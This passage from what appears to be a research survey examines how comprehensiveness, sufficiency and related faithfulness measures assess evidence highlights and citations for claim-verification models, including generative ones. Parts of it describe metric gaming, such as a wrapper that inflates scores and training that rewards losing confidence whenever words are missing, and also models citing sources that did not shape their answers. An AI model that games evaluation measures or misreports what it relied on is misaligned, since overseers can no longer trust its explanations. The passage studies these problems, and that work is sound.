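Zhou and Shah then checked whether the search had merely exploited the scores. The search also did best on a related measure, the share of words one must delete before the label changes, with 25.2% compared with LIME's 28.1%. They next added random noise to the rankings, because a ranking that depends on a few lucky combinations of words should score much worse when the order changes. The search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of other methods but stayed the highest. Zhou and Shah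 conclude that the search overfits to the model slightly at most.

Both checks still delete words and observe how the same model responds. Zhou and Shah ran a third, more independent check. They gave the reviews random labels, planted words or sentences that revealed the new label, and trained models on the altered reviews. A model could do well only by using the planted text, so the right highlight was known in advance. The table gives the share of the planted words that each method ranked at the top. In the last row, the planted words were common ones such as "a" and "the", swapped to match the label.

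| Planted text | Beam search | LIME | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, both labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Sentences, one label only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Sentences, both labels | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Swapped common words, both labels | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The search won only one of these comparisons outright. Plain gradients had by far the worst comprehensiveness apart from random rankings, yet they found more of the planted sentences than the search did when both labels had them. So the search's higher erasure scores did not reliably make it better at finding what the model used. But it was no worse than LIME overall, which counts against the idea that searching produces mostly nonsense.

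A score may be more likely to rise without a better explanation on FEVER than on short reviews. There are roughly 10⁴⁵ ways to choose 33 tokens from a 327-token article, so a search has far more chances to find a combination that changes the verifier's output for odd reasons. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, warn that unconstrained optimisation of a network's input inevitably produces inputs unlike its training data. They point to image classifiers that confidently recognise objects in what looks like random noise.

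Their own method also optimises highlights for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but it encourages neighbouring words to have similar importance and adds noise during the search. This favours phrases like "Crawford married four times" over scattered commas. However, the highlight then partly reflects a human preference for connected phrases, and it would be misleading if the verifier actually relied on scattered words.

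### Training the verifier to score well

Researchers can also put the scores into the verifier's training. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, trained classifiers to label texts correctly and, at the same time, to lose confidence without the highlighted words and keep it with only those words. They wanted explanations that were both faithful and convincing, and had no intention of gaming the tests. Their results on SST nevertheless contain a warning:

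| Training | Highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8% |
| With the scores | Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0% |
| With the scores | Human-marked words | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8% |
| With the scores | Reverse of the human markings | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5% |
| With the scores | Random | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1% |

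After this training, random highlights had higher comprehensiveness than integrated gradients had on an ordinary classifier. The trained classifier had no way to predict which words a random highlight would contain, so it had probably learned to lose confidence whenever words were missing. This behavior is a mild, unplanned version of Hsia and colleagues' wrapper. The sufficiency scores were less misleading, because random highlights did worse on them than integrated gradients did on the ordinary classifier.

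The rise for integrated gradients, from 0.119 to 0.292, is harder to interpret. Training may have made the classifier depend more on the words that integrated gradients selects, which would make the highlights more faithful to the new classifier. Some of the rise may also come from the general sensitivity to missing words. Comparing the highlights with random ones on the same newly trained classifier would help separate these two effects.

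On FEVER, the sentence-level training by Atanasova and colleagues, which rewarded selections that did well on both tests, made the selected sentences much more sufficient but hardly increased how much the verdicts depended on them. With only the selected sentences, the system kept its verdict on 97.4% of claims, up from 85.1% before the training. Without them, it kept its verdict on 83.6%, down from 85.1%. Cues in the claims may be one reason for the small drop, because the system was still right about 73.9% of claims when it received no evidence, compared with 75.7% before the training.

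Some individual highlights improved. For the claim that Zoey Deutch did not portray Rosemarie Hathaway in *Vampire Academy*, the original system highlighted a sentence giving her date of birth and profession. After the extra training, it highlighted the sentence that names the role. But across the dataset, agreement with human-marked evidence fell from an F1 of 93.9 to 93.3, so the highlighted evidence did not get better overall despite the large gain in sufficiency.

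### Comparing methods on one fixed verifier

The deliberate gaming that Hsia and colleagues demonstrated mainly threatens comparisons between verifiers. A supplier could wrap a poor verifier and advertise a comprehensiveness of 0.91, and a buyer might prefer it to an unwrapped one that scores 0.30. Researchers who compare several attribution methods on one verifier they trained themselves don't face this risk, because nobody else could have wrapped it. Even on a wrapped verifier, LIME and random highlights both scored 0.91, so the comparison would have been uninformative but would not have favoured either method.

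Holding the verifier fixed does not prevent accidental inflation of the score, because a search changes only the highlights. Beam search will beat LIME on a score that beam search maximises, which is evidence that the search works, not that its highlights are more faithful. An intentionally wrong method can also score highly. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a "bizarrely incorrect attribution" for image models that outperformed leading methods on existing measures.

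The way a test uses importance scores can also favour one method. ERASER deletes the same number of tokens for every method at each length. Some newer tests instead use the scores to decide how much of each token's information to remove, so the total removed can differ between methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that this can penalise some methods unfairly, and corrects for the expected loss of information.

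A search result is still a useful reference point. For the FEVER verifiers that Hase and colleagues tested, LIME reached about 90% of the comprehensiveness that local search found. This percentage is easier to interpret than LIME's score of 33.86 alone, because no one knows in advance how high a particular verifier's score can go. The search may not have found the true maximum, so LIME reached at most about 90% of it.

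To decide whether the search's highlights are better than LIME's, researchers need a test that neither method optimised. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, where they trained language models to mention an inserted word in their explanations only if it had changed their answer. They found no sign that the models were gaming the reward by writing very short explanations or copying the question. They also tested the models on a different kind of insertion, a phrase revealing the user's opinion. Only one of the two models trained on random words improved on this test, even though training had greatly raised both models' scores on random words.

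## Do comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree with other faithfulness measures?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree only partly with other faithfulness measures, and they sometimes disagree with each other. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared six measures and recommended these two because they were the best at distinguishing real highlights from random ones. That is a fairly easy test, and different measures still rank the same attribution methods differently. Some researchers attribute the disagreement to measurement error, while others think the measures test different claims about a highlight. Most of the evidence comes from text classification and images rather than claim verification.

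### Four alternatives

Leave-one-out correlation is the simplest alternative. A researcher deletes one token at a time, restoring it before deleting the next, and records how far the verdict's probability falls. The researcher then ranks the tokens by these falls and compares the ranking with an attribution method's, usually with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention this way in *Attention is not Explanation*. The correlation was about 0.375 higher on average for a simple network that processes each word separately than for a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions and mixes information between words. The result therefore depends on the network as well as on the explanation method. Leave-one-out also misses duplicate evidence, because deleting only one copy can have little effect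 on the verdict's probability.

Another approach tracks whether the verdict changes instead of how far its probability falls. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) uses two such measures. The first is the percentage of verdicts that change when the top-ranked token is deleted, where higher is better. The second is the average share of tokens one must delete, in order of importance, before the verdict changes, where lower is better. Both depend on the verifier's original confidence, so equally good highlights will look worse on a more confident verifier. With two labels, a verdict at 0.55 changes after a fall of just over 0.05, but a verdict at 0.99 needs a fall of more than 0.49.

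Infidelity tests the importance scores themselves. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for any kind of change to an input. When the change is a deletion of tokens and each score estimates the effect of deleting its token, it becomes:

infidelity = average of (sum of the deleted tokens' scores − actual fall in probability)²

Infidelity averages the squared error over many different deletions, so lower is better. In an invented example, an article has two sentences that each prove a claim. Deleting either one lowers the probability by 0.01, and deleting both lowers it by 0.70. If each sentence has a score of 0.01, the scores fit the single deletions exactly but miss the joint one by 0.68. Scores of 0.35 fit the joint deletion but miss each single one by 0.34. Averaged over the three deletions, infidelity is 0.154 for the first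 pair of scores and 0.077 for the second. The best possible scores, about 0.24 each, still leave 0.051, because no pair of scores fits all three deletions. Infidelity doesn't apply to a plain highlight, which has no scores to add.

The choice of deletions also determines which attribution method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that if each change removes one feature, leave-one-out deletion produces the best explanation. If the changes are tiny, gradients are best, and a particular weighting of larger deletions favours Shapley values. Two studies that report infidelity could therefore use different deletions and correctly reach opposite rankings.

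*Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) uses a measure called adversarial sensitivity. It tests whether an explanation changes after a small edit that changes the model's output but should not change the meaning, rather than measuring the effect of erasing the highlight. Suppose replacing "married" with "wed" in the Joan Crawford evidence changed the verdict from "supported" to "refuted". Something in the model's processing must have changed, so a faithful explanation should change too. Passing the test is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, since a random ranking would also change. The results differed notably from those of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and leave-one-out correlation.

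Adversarial sensitivity can also conflict with max-sensitivity, another measure by Yeh and colleagues, which is the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. They treat a low value as desirable, though they note that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score. If one of those slight changes reverses the verdict, an explanation that does well on adversarial sensitivity will do badly on max-sensitivity.

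### Telling real highlights from random ones

Chan, Kong and Liang needed a way to evaluate the measures without knowing which explanations were truly faithful. They introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a measure F prefers explanation u to explanation v, given that u really is more faithful:

D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

Nobody can observe the condition directly, so the researchers took u from an attribution method, generated v at random, and counted how often each measure gave u the better score. They tested comprehensiveness, sufficiency, both verdict-change measures, a correlation between a token's importance and the effect of removing it, and a similar correlation for adding tokens back. The models classified the sentiment of reviews and the topics of news articles, so the study has no claim verification data.

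Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had higher diagnosticity than the other four measures and needed fewer runs of the model. The difference in runs would be large on FEVER, where an average article has about 327 tokens. Leave-one-out deletion would take 328 runs on such an article, including one on the full text, while comprehensiveness or sufficiency would take six with ERASER's five rationale lengths.

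The recommendation depends on random highlights being less faithful than the attribution method's highlights. Chan, Kong and Liang show that the error in the estimate is no larger than the share of pairs for which this is false. Suppose a measure scores the attribution method's highlight higher in 75% of pairs. If the random highlight is the more faithful one in 5% of pairs, the measure's true diagnosticity lies between 0.70 and 0.80. If that share is 40%, it could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.

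ERASER's FEVER results give some reason to doubt the assumption. Attention scored almost the same as random highlighting on both tests, and gradients scored slightly worse than random on sufficiency. If those scores are right, either highlight in many of the pairs would be about equally likely to be the more faithful one. The scores could also be wrong because the tests missed better highlights. We can't use diagnosticity to decide between these explanations, because calculating it requires the assumption in question. The assumption fails completely for a verifier that responds only to the claim, since no highlight in the evidence is more faithful than any other.

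LIME's built-in advantage on deletion tests can also raise those tests' diagnosticity. A measure that separates LIME from random words may still be poor at separating LIME from integrated gradients, the kind of comparison researchers usually want to make.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, replaced the random explanations with ones that should be unfaithful by design. They made two edited versions of a language model, mostly by supplying false facts in the prompt. For example, one version treats Rihanna as a researcher and the other treats her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "She is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

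Their experiments did not test comprehensiveness or sufficiency. They include a fact-checking task, but its questions come without evidence text, and the measures apply to written explanations rather than highlights. The results still show how far diagnosticity can depend on the model. One measure replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and records how much the answer's probability changes. On the fact-checking task, it scored the faithful explanation higher in 82.4% of pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, but in only 28.0% for Gemma-2-9B. The most reliable measure, which rewords the written reasoning, had a diagnosticity above 50% for both models on all four tasks, but the difference from 50% was statistically significant in only five of the eight cases. On multi-step reasoning, no measure was significantly better than 50%. A ranking of measures from one set of classifiers, like that of Chan,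 Kong and Liang, may therefore not hold for a different verifier.

Ties can also lower diagnosticity, because a tie counts as a failure to rank the faithful explanation higher. When the same measure recorded only whether Qwen's answer changed, its diagnosticity fell from 0.824 to 0.008, so most pairs must have received equal scores. A diagnosticity below 0.5 therefore doesn't always mean that a measure ranks unfaithful explanations above faithful ones.

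### Erasing words in part

ERASER's tests either delete a token or keep it, so they treat tokens with importance scores of 0.9 and 0.3 the same if both make the cutoff. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) instead erase each token in proportion to its importance.

A language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, and soft erasure sets some of these to zero at random. Suppose "married" has an importance of 0.9 and "times" has 0.3. The soft comprehensiveness test gives each number for "married" a 90% chance of becoming zero and each number for "times" a 30% chance. The soft sufficiency test reverses this, so "married" loses about 10% of its numbers and "times" about 70%. The researcher no longer has to choose a rationale length. If every highlighted token has an importance of 1 and every other token 0, soft erasure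 is the same as replacing whole tokens with zeros.

Zhao and Aletras compared the two kinds of erasure on movie reviews, news topics, medical trial reports and reading-comprehension questions. Their versions of both scores use the normalisation by Carton and colleagues. Soft erasure had higher diagnosticity:

| Test | Whole tokens erased | Soft erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
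| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Only one of the four figures is above 0.5, even though Chan, Kong and Liang had recommended both tests a year earlier. Ties may partly explain the low figures. This form of normalisation sets negative differences to zero, so two highlights can easily get the same score. If 40% of pairs tied and a test chose correctly in 65% of the rest, its diagnosticity would be 0.39. The improvement from soft erasure could come from more correct choices among untied pairs or from fewer ties, and reporting the number of ties would help to separate the two.

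Under soft erasure, the measures still ranked attribution methods differently. Soft erasure also has its own problems, because the total information it removes depends on the size of a method's scores, and a word with a random half of its embedding values set to zero is unfamiliar to the model. Later work has adopted it anyway. For example, *Noiser* (2025) adds soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency and treats the sum as a single faithfulness score.

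### Dependence and adequacy

Shanklin and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure different properties, which would weaken the case for adding their scores. They call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model and input, the measures rank two explanations in opposite orders. They use an artificial model with four features to prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are rank-non-equivalent.

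We can see why by separating what the two parts of an input do alone from what they do together. Write ∅ for the input with no evidence but with the claim still in place, and leave out the subscript for the verdict. The interaction between a rationale and the leftover text is:

interaction = m(x) − m(r) − m(x∖r) + m(∅)

Rearranging the definitions of the two scores gives:

comprehensiveness = [m(r) − m(∅)] + interaction

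sufficiency = [m(x∖r) − m(∅)] + interaction

A positive interaction raises both scores, which improves comprehensiveness and worsens sufficiency. The table applies this to the artificial model, assuming the model scores an empty input as zero.

| Rationale | Rationale alone | Leftover alone | Interaction | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
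| Features 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Features 3 and 4 have slightly less effect on their own, but they interact more strongly with the features outside the rationale. Deleting features 3 and 4 removes those interactions, and so does keeping only those two.

If the interaction were always zero, the two scores would add up to m(x) − m(∅), which is the same for every rationale. Improving one score would then improve the other equally, so the tests could never disagree about two rationales for the same claim. For a two-label verifier, the tests would also agree if the evidence added up on another scale, such as log-odds, before the verifier converted it to a probability. If the tests rank two rationales for the same claim in opposite orders, the verifier must therefore have responded to words in combination. Pieces of evidence that work only together produce a positive interaction,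 and duplicate evidence produces a negative one. *GCE-MIL* (2026) uses the same two situations to argue that necessity and sufficiency are logically independent in the analysis of tissue images.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the two scores test different claims about a highlight. Comprehensiveness tests whether the verdict would lose support without the marked words, while sufficiency tests whether those words are enough on their own. The marking alone doesn't show which claim is intended. When one score is good and the other bad, both scores can be right, because the highlight may satisfy one claim and fail the other. On this view, a developer should decide what the highlight is meant to show readers before choosing a test, a question that *Noiser*'s sum leaves open.

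### Is the disagreement measurement error?

The opposing view is that faithfulness is a single hidden quality, which each measure estimates imperfectly. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) tests measures by adding disturbances and checking whether the results stay consistent. Faithfulness measures for images did poorly, as their rankings of explanation methods were easily disturbed. The paper also cites earlier studies in which the rankings changed when hidden pixels were replaced with a different value, such as black instead of uniform values. Users who want to know which parts of a picture mattered don't care about that choice, so it is reasonable to call the resulting disagreement an error. The paper recommends using several kinds of measure together.

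This evidence concerns a measure whose results are inconsistent when an incidental setting changes. Even if researchers measured both perfectly, comprehensiveness and sufficiency need not agree, as the artificial model shows with scores that contain no noise. That one example is enough to establish rank non-equivalence, but it doesn't show how often real verifiers behave this way. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly criticized the habit of proof by counterexample in research on explanation methods. They considered it unproductive because nearly every method has some counterexample.

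In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) compared necessity and sufficiency in eight recent models and settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. They used two artificial tasks. In one, the model matched a client with a financial adviser, and in the other it rated the risk of a prompt. The model also named the three factors that had influenced it most. The researchers measured each factor's necessity by changing or removing it, and its sufficiency by keeping it while hiding the other changeable information. The correlation between the two resulting rankings of the named factors ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 across models on the adviser task and from 0.38 to 0.87 on the prompt task.

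Both views can explain these numbers. The factors a decision depended on were often not the ones that could sustain it, as Shanklin and colleagues would expect. But each score came from only three trials, so it could take just four values if all three were valid, and noise alone would lower the correlation. On the adviser task, the necessity test also replaced a detail with a contrasting one, while the sufficiency test marked the other details as unknown. On the prompt task, both tests removed text, and agreement was higher. Some of the disagreement on the adviser task may come from comparing two different kinds of change, though the tasks also differed in the number of factors.

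Another experiment by Pawar and colleagues shows that how much the choice of replacement matters can vary. On the adviser task, the average necessity of the first, second and third factors was 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322 with contrasting replacements, and 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254 when they blanked the details, so the order stayed the same. On the prompt task, replacing a risky passage with another of the same type gave 0.311, 0.331 and 0.307, and the order almost disappeared. This last result is reasonable, since such a replacement keeps most of the original information.

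The best available evidence for claim verification is ERASER's comparison on real verification data from FEVER, where gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. Both gaps were small and came from a single trained verifier, so another training run might have removed them. Even if the ranking reversed consistently across runs, that would not prove that the verifier was combining evidence, because its reaction to text broken by erasure would also appear as interaction in the formula.

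*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports median rank correlations below 0.5 between attribution methods that people often treat as interchangeable, and argues that such disagreement is informative only if the methods compute the same quantity. The same rule applies to faithfulness tests. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency run the verifier on different texts and compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect identical rankings. But two versions of comprehensiveness that differ only in the symbol for a missing word are meant to compute the same quantity, so if their rankings conflict, at least one is unreliable for that purpose.

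Researchers could take this further on FEVER by training several verifiers with different seeds, separating claims with duplicate evidence from claims that need two sentences together, and calculating the interaction for the same rationales with each verifier. If Shanklin and colleagues are right, the interaction should be mostly negative in the first group and positive in the second, whatever the seed. If the disagreements are mostly noise, they should change from seed to seed. Beyond the two tests, the calculation needs only one more run, using the claim without evidence.

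### A fact-check with two sources

Duplicate sources are common in fact-checking, so the choice between dependence and adequacy matters in practice. Suppose a verifier checks the claim that a town's bridge opened in 2019. A newspaper headline reads "Bridge opened in 2019", and the council's website says "Bridge open since 2019". Given both sources, the verifier assigns "supported" a probability of 0.96. One attribution method highlights the headline, and another highlights "in 2019" and "since 2019". Each highlight has four words, and the probabilities are invented.

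| Highlight | Rationale only | Sufficiency | After deletion | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The headline | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Both dates | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

The headline is enough on its own to support the verdict, but the verdict doesn't depend on it. The dates are not enough on their own, because they don't show what happened in 2019, but deleting them damages both proofs. Sufficiency ranks the headline first and comprehensiveness ranks the dates first, and both rankings are correct because the measures test different things.

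A reader who wants one source to check is better off with the headline. An editor might instead want to know whether the verdict would survive if the newspaper withdrew its story. The headline's low comprehensiveness shows that the verifier would still return "supported" based on the council's website. But the verifier may be wrong to do so if the council copied the date from the newspaper, because the website would then be no better a source than the headline. The editor would need to delete both to see how much the verdict depends on that one report. An erasure test treats the sources as separate pieces of text and doesn't account for where they came from.

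The distinction also matters when developers turn these scores into a training goal. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) trains language models to detect misinformation and scores the written steps that lead to each verdict. It measures how much steps contribute by removing them, gives a rationale a lower necessity score when many of its steps contribute little, and discourages rationales in which a few steps would have been enough. This should reduce padding. But if one step cites the newspaper and another cites the council, removing either doesn't change the verdict, so both contributions look small. The training could then teach a model to leave out the second source, which a fact-checker would normally want as corroboration.

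## How can the tests be applied to generative language models?

A generative language model writes its verdict as text, so researchers must turn that text into a probability and decide what counts as the rationale. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are also harder to interpret, because a large model may have memorized whether a claim is true and keep its verdict when researchers remove the evidence. No study appears to have published both scores, calculated from verdict probabilities, for a generative verifier on FEVER. The closest published results are counts of changed verdicts or come from question answering.

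### Turning a written verdict into a probability

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the prompt asks for the verdict alone, a researcher can read the probabilities of the tokens that begin each label. Suppose these are 0.72 for "supported", 0.06 for "refuted" and 0.12 for NEI, with the other 0.10 spread over unrelated words. Dividing the three label probabilities by their total of 0.90 gives 0.80, 0.07 and 0.13, which the researcher can use in the ERASER formulas.

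Many models write out their reasoning before the verdict, so the label's probability depends on that reasoning. If the reasoning repeats that Joan Crawford married four times, deleting the passage that says so but keeping the reasoning leaves the fact in the input. The model should therefore write new reasoning after every deletion.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score whole statements instead of labels, for models that answer questions with citations. With C for all the source text, E for the cited sentences and r for the statement, they calculate:

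probability drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

probability hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

These are comprehensiveness and sufficiency computed with log probabilities, with the sign of sufficiency reversed. Differences in logarithms measure ratios, so a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.45 counts the same as one from 0.02 to 0.01, and the values are not comparable with ERASER's. The model's earlier statements also stay in the input, so the deletion does not remove a fact that one of them repeats.

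Some providers do not reveal token probabilities. In that case, a researcher can ask the same question many times with random sampling switched on and use the share of runs that return each verdict instead.

Running the model once per input and recording whether the verdict changes takes less computation. Sun defines both scores this way, but her sufficiency score counts unchanged verdicts, so higher is better. A single run cannot detect a fall in the verdict's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 if the verdict stays the same. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) proves a related result for models that always write the most likely token. If the model gives each token it writes a probability close to 1, a changed answer implies a real shift in its probabilities, but an unchanged answer does not rule one out.

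### Citations as rationales

An attribution method can supply the rationale, but a generative model can also provide its own by citing or quoting a passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also influenced the statement. If a model answers from memory and then finds a matching passage, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalisation.

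To look for it, they had the language model Command R+ answer questions from retrieved passages. They then copied a few words of its answer into a relevant passage that it had not cited, and asked again. Among the answers that repeated those words, 57% cited the altered passage for them. When they copied the words into an unrelated passage instead, 12% did.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* and added a control run without the copied words. For relevant but uncited passages, they found rates of 9.1% to 14.8% on three Wikipedia-based datasets and 2.9% on a web-based one. The control does not explain why these rates are so far below 57%, because the control rate for such passages was zero. The two studies also used different models and counted different answers.

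The control did matter for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. The model cited those passages every time without the copied words, so the raw rates of 79% to 90% do not show widespread post-rationalisation.

Chuang and colleagues use erasure to choose better citations. For each of up to ten candidate citations, they add the probability drop and the probability hold, then keep the candidate with the highest total. This method and further training on the chosen citations raised the average citation score on a question-answering benchmark from 73.8 to 79.1. GPT-4o assigns that score by judging whether the cited text supports the statement, so it measures correctness and not faithfulness.

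### A procedure for cited passages

The following procedure adapts both tests to a verifier that cites numbered passages.

1. Give the model the claim and all the passages. Tell it to use only the passages and to answer NEI if they do not settle the claim. Run it 20 times, and take the most common verdict as the original one and the passages usually cited for it as the rationale.
2. Delete the cited passages and their titles, renumber the rest, and run the model 20 more times.
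3. Keep only the cited passages and run it again.
4. Remove every passage and run it on the claim alone.
5. As a control, delete only an uncited passage of similar length.

For the Crawford claim with five passages, one of them cited, the counts might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Input | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five passages | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Cited passage deleted | 12 | 1 | 7 |
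| Cited passage only | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Claim only | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Uncited passage deleted | 19 | 0 | 1 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. With only 20 runs per input, the margins of error are about 0.23 and 0.16, so the sufficiency score could easily be due to chance. With 200 runs, the margins shrink to about 0.07 and 0.05.

Providing all the passages raised the share of "supported" verdicts from 0.55 to 0.95, and deleting the cited passage removed 0.35 of that 0.40 increase, so the citation identifies most of what the evidence contributed. But the model returned "supported" in more than half of the runs without evidence, against its instructions.

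Testing every passage separately takes a lot of computation. Faizan and Alharthi give their model ten passages per question, which requires 11 runs, and they switched deletion off for their full set of 7,405 questions. They therefore report deletion results only for a worked example, in which one cited passage had little influence and seven uncited ones changed the output. This contrast is weaker than it looks because they set the threshold for "influential" near the median for each question, which labels about half the passages influential by design.

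### Deleting cited sentences on FEVER

Deng and colleagues ran the experiment closest to an erasure test of generative verifiers on FEVER. They repeated the deletion four times, each time removing the sentences the model had just cited and asking for a new verdict. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each verifier kept.

| Verifier | Accuracy with full text | Kept after one deletion | Kept after four |
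|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama, trained on deletions | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

The later rounds help to separate memory from overlapping evidence. A verdict based on a remembered fact should survive every round, while one that rests on a second sentence should change once that sentence has been cited and deleted too. Gemini's drop from 25% to 2% suggests that most of its surviving verdicts rested on other sentences. Llama's 32% is better evidence of memory, but it is not conclusive, because Deng and colleagues found that models sometimes cite sentences that do not exist, and such citations delete nothing.

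When the models changed their verdicts, they mostly moved to "not enough information", as they should. Switches between "supported" and "refuted" made up at most 1% of cases on FEVER.

Deng and colleagues attribute the 89% after ordinary fine-tuning to memorised facts, but another possible explanation is that the training data contained no NEI claims. Without examples where NEI was right, the model may have stopped using the label, much as Qiu and colleagues' Qwen model stopped recognising insufficient passages after training on placeholders.

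Their remedy trains the model on each article twice, once in full, labelled with the correct verdict, and once without the marked evidence, labelled NEI. To catch evidence that annotators had missed, they also removed sentences that at least two of three other language models identified as support. The resulting 1% is suspiciously low, because a verifier should keep its verdict when the article still contains proof that it did not cite. The model may have learned to recognise signs of deletion instead of judging the remaining text. Deleting an irrelevant sentence would test this, because the verdict should then stay the same.

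Deng and colleagues did not run the opposite test of keeping only the cited sentences. The gpt-6-luna experiment with shortened FEVER articles is similar, but it measures accuracy.

### Knowing a fact and using it

Language models can often judge a claim without any evidence. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that every model it tested did better than chance from the claim alone on HoVer, FEVEROUS and Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims. Adding the correct evidence raised accuracy by at most 0.20. Retrieved passages can even make language models less accurate, as Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found for climate claims from social media in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*

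Language models are especially likely to recall the facts in FEVER from memory because those facts come from Wikipedia. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) had language models write text about a claim and checked whether the text contained the marked evidence. It contained the evidence more often for FEVER than for SciFact or AVeriTeC, a more recent dataset with evidence from the web.

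A model that gives the correct verdict from the claim alone is not necessarily relying on memory, since it can also predict verdicts from the wording of FEVER claims. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) trained a model from scratch, so the model had no earlier knowledge of Wikipedia. With the claim visible, the model reached about 84% accuracy on FEVER, but it tended to keep its verdict when the researchers swapped the evidence.

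In a claim-only run, a model instructed to rely strictly on the evidence should return NEI even if it could answer from memory. Testing its memory requires a prompt that tells it to use general knowledge, as Deng and colleagues did in a separate analysis. If the model then has no answer, memory is unlikely to explain a verdict that stays the same after deletion, and overlapping evidence is a more likely explanation. If it gives the same verdict, memory is a possible explanation, but the model may still have relied on the passages when they were available.

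In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured this difference in question answering. They replaced a date or other number with a false one throughout the retrieved passages, then asked the same question again. An answer with the false value must have come from the passages, and an answer with the original value must have come from the model's memory. Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory.

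Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values without any passages, yet in 191 of those cases it followed the altered passage. A claim-only run would have correctly shown that the model knew these facts, but in most cases the model had not relied on that knowledge.

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. It kept 56% of its accuracy on FEVER when its cited sentences were deleted, but only 15.7% of its answers followed its memory when the passages contradicted it. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a model may rely on memory when the evidence is missing and follow the text when the evidence is present. An unchanged verdict after deletion is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the passage in the original run.

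Abbas and colleagues tested deletion directly. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory above a randomly chosen answer from the passages, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Deleting one passage at a time scored 0.541 to 0.667. *ContextCite* (2024), which estimates the influence of each piece of text from many random deletions, scored 0.507. Their explanation for these scores is that deletion removes support for every possible answer at once, whereas a false value forces the model to choose.

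Substitution has its own weaknesses. The result depends on how believable the false date is: Qwen2.5-7B had a memory rate of 4.6% when the date was moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of cases, the output of the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, included both dates and an objection to the source. In an earlier version of the test, Abbas and colleagues left the true value in passage titles, which roughly doubled the rates.

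### Replacing evidence with generated text

Generated replacements can also avoid the unfamiliar inputs that deletion creates. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) tested this on Gemma-2b, a small language model that predicts the next token, comparing a version fine-tuned for each task with a general instruction-following version.

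They measured the probability the model assigned to each altered text and called the text unfamiliar if it was less probable than 99% of a sample of original texts. The table gives the share of altered movie-review sentences that were unfamiliar by this measure. The ranges cover the results for six attribution methods, which chose the words to alter.

| Alteration | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
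|---|---|---|
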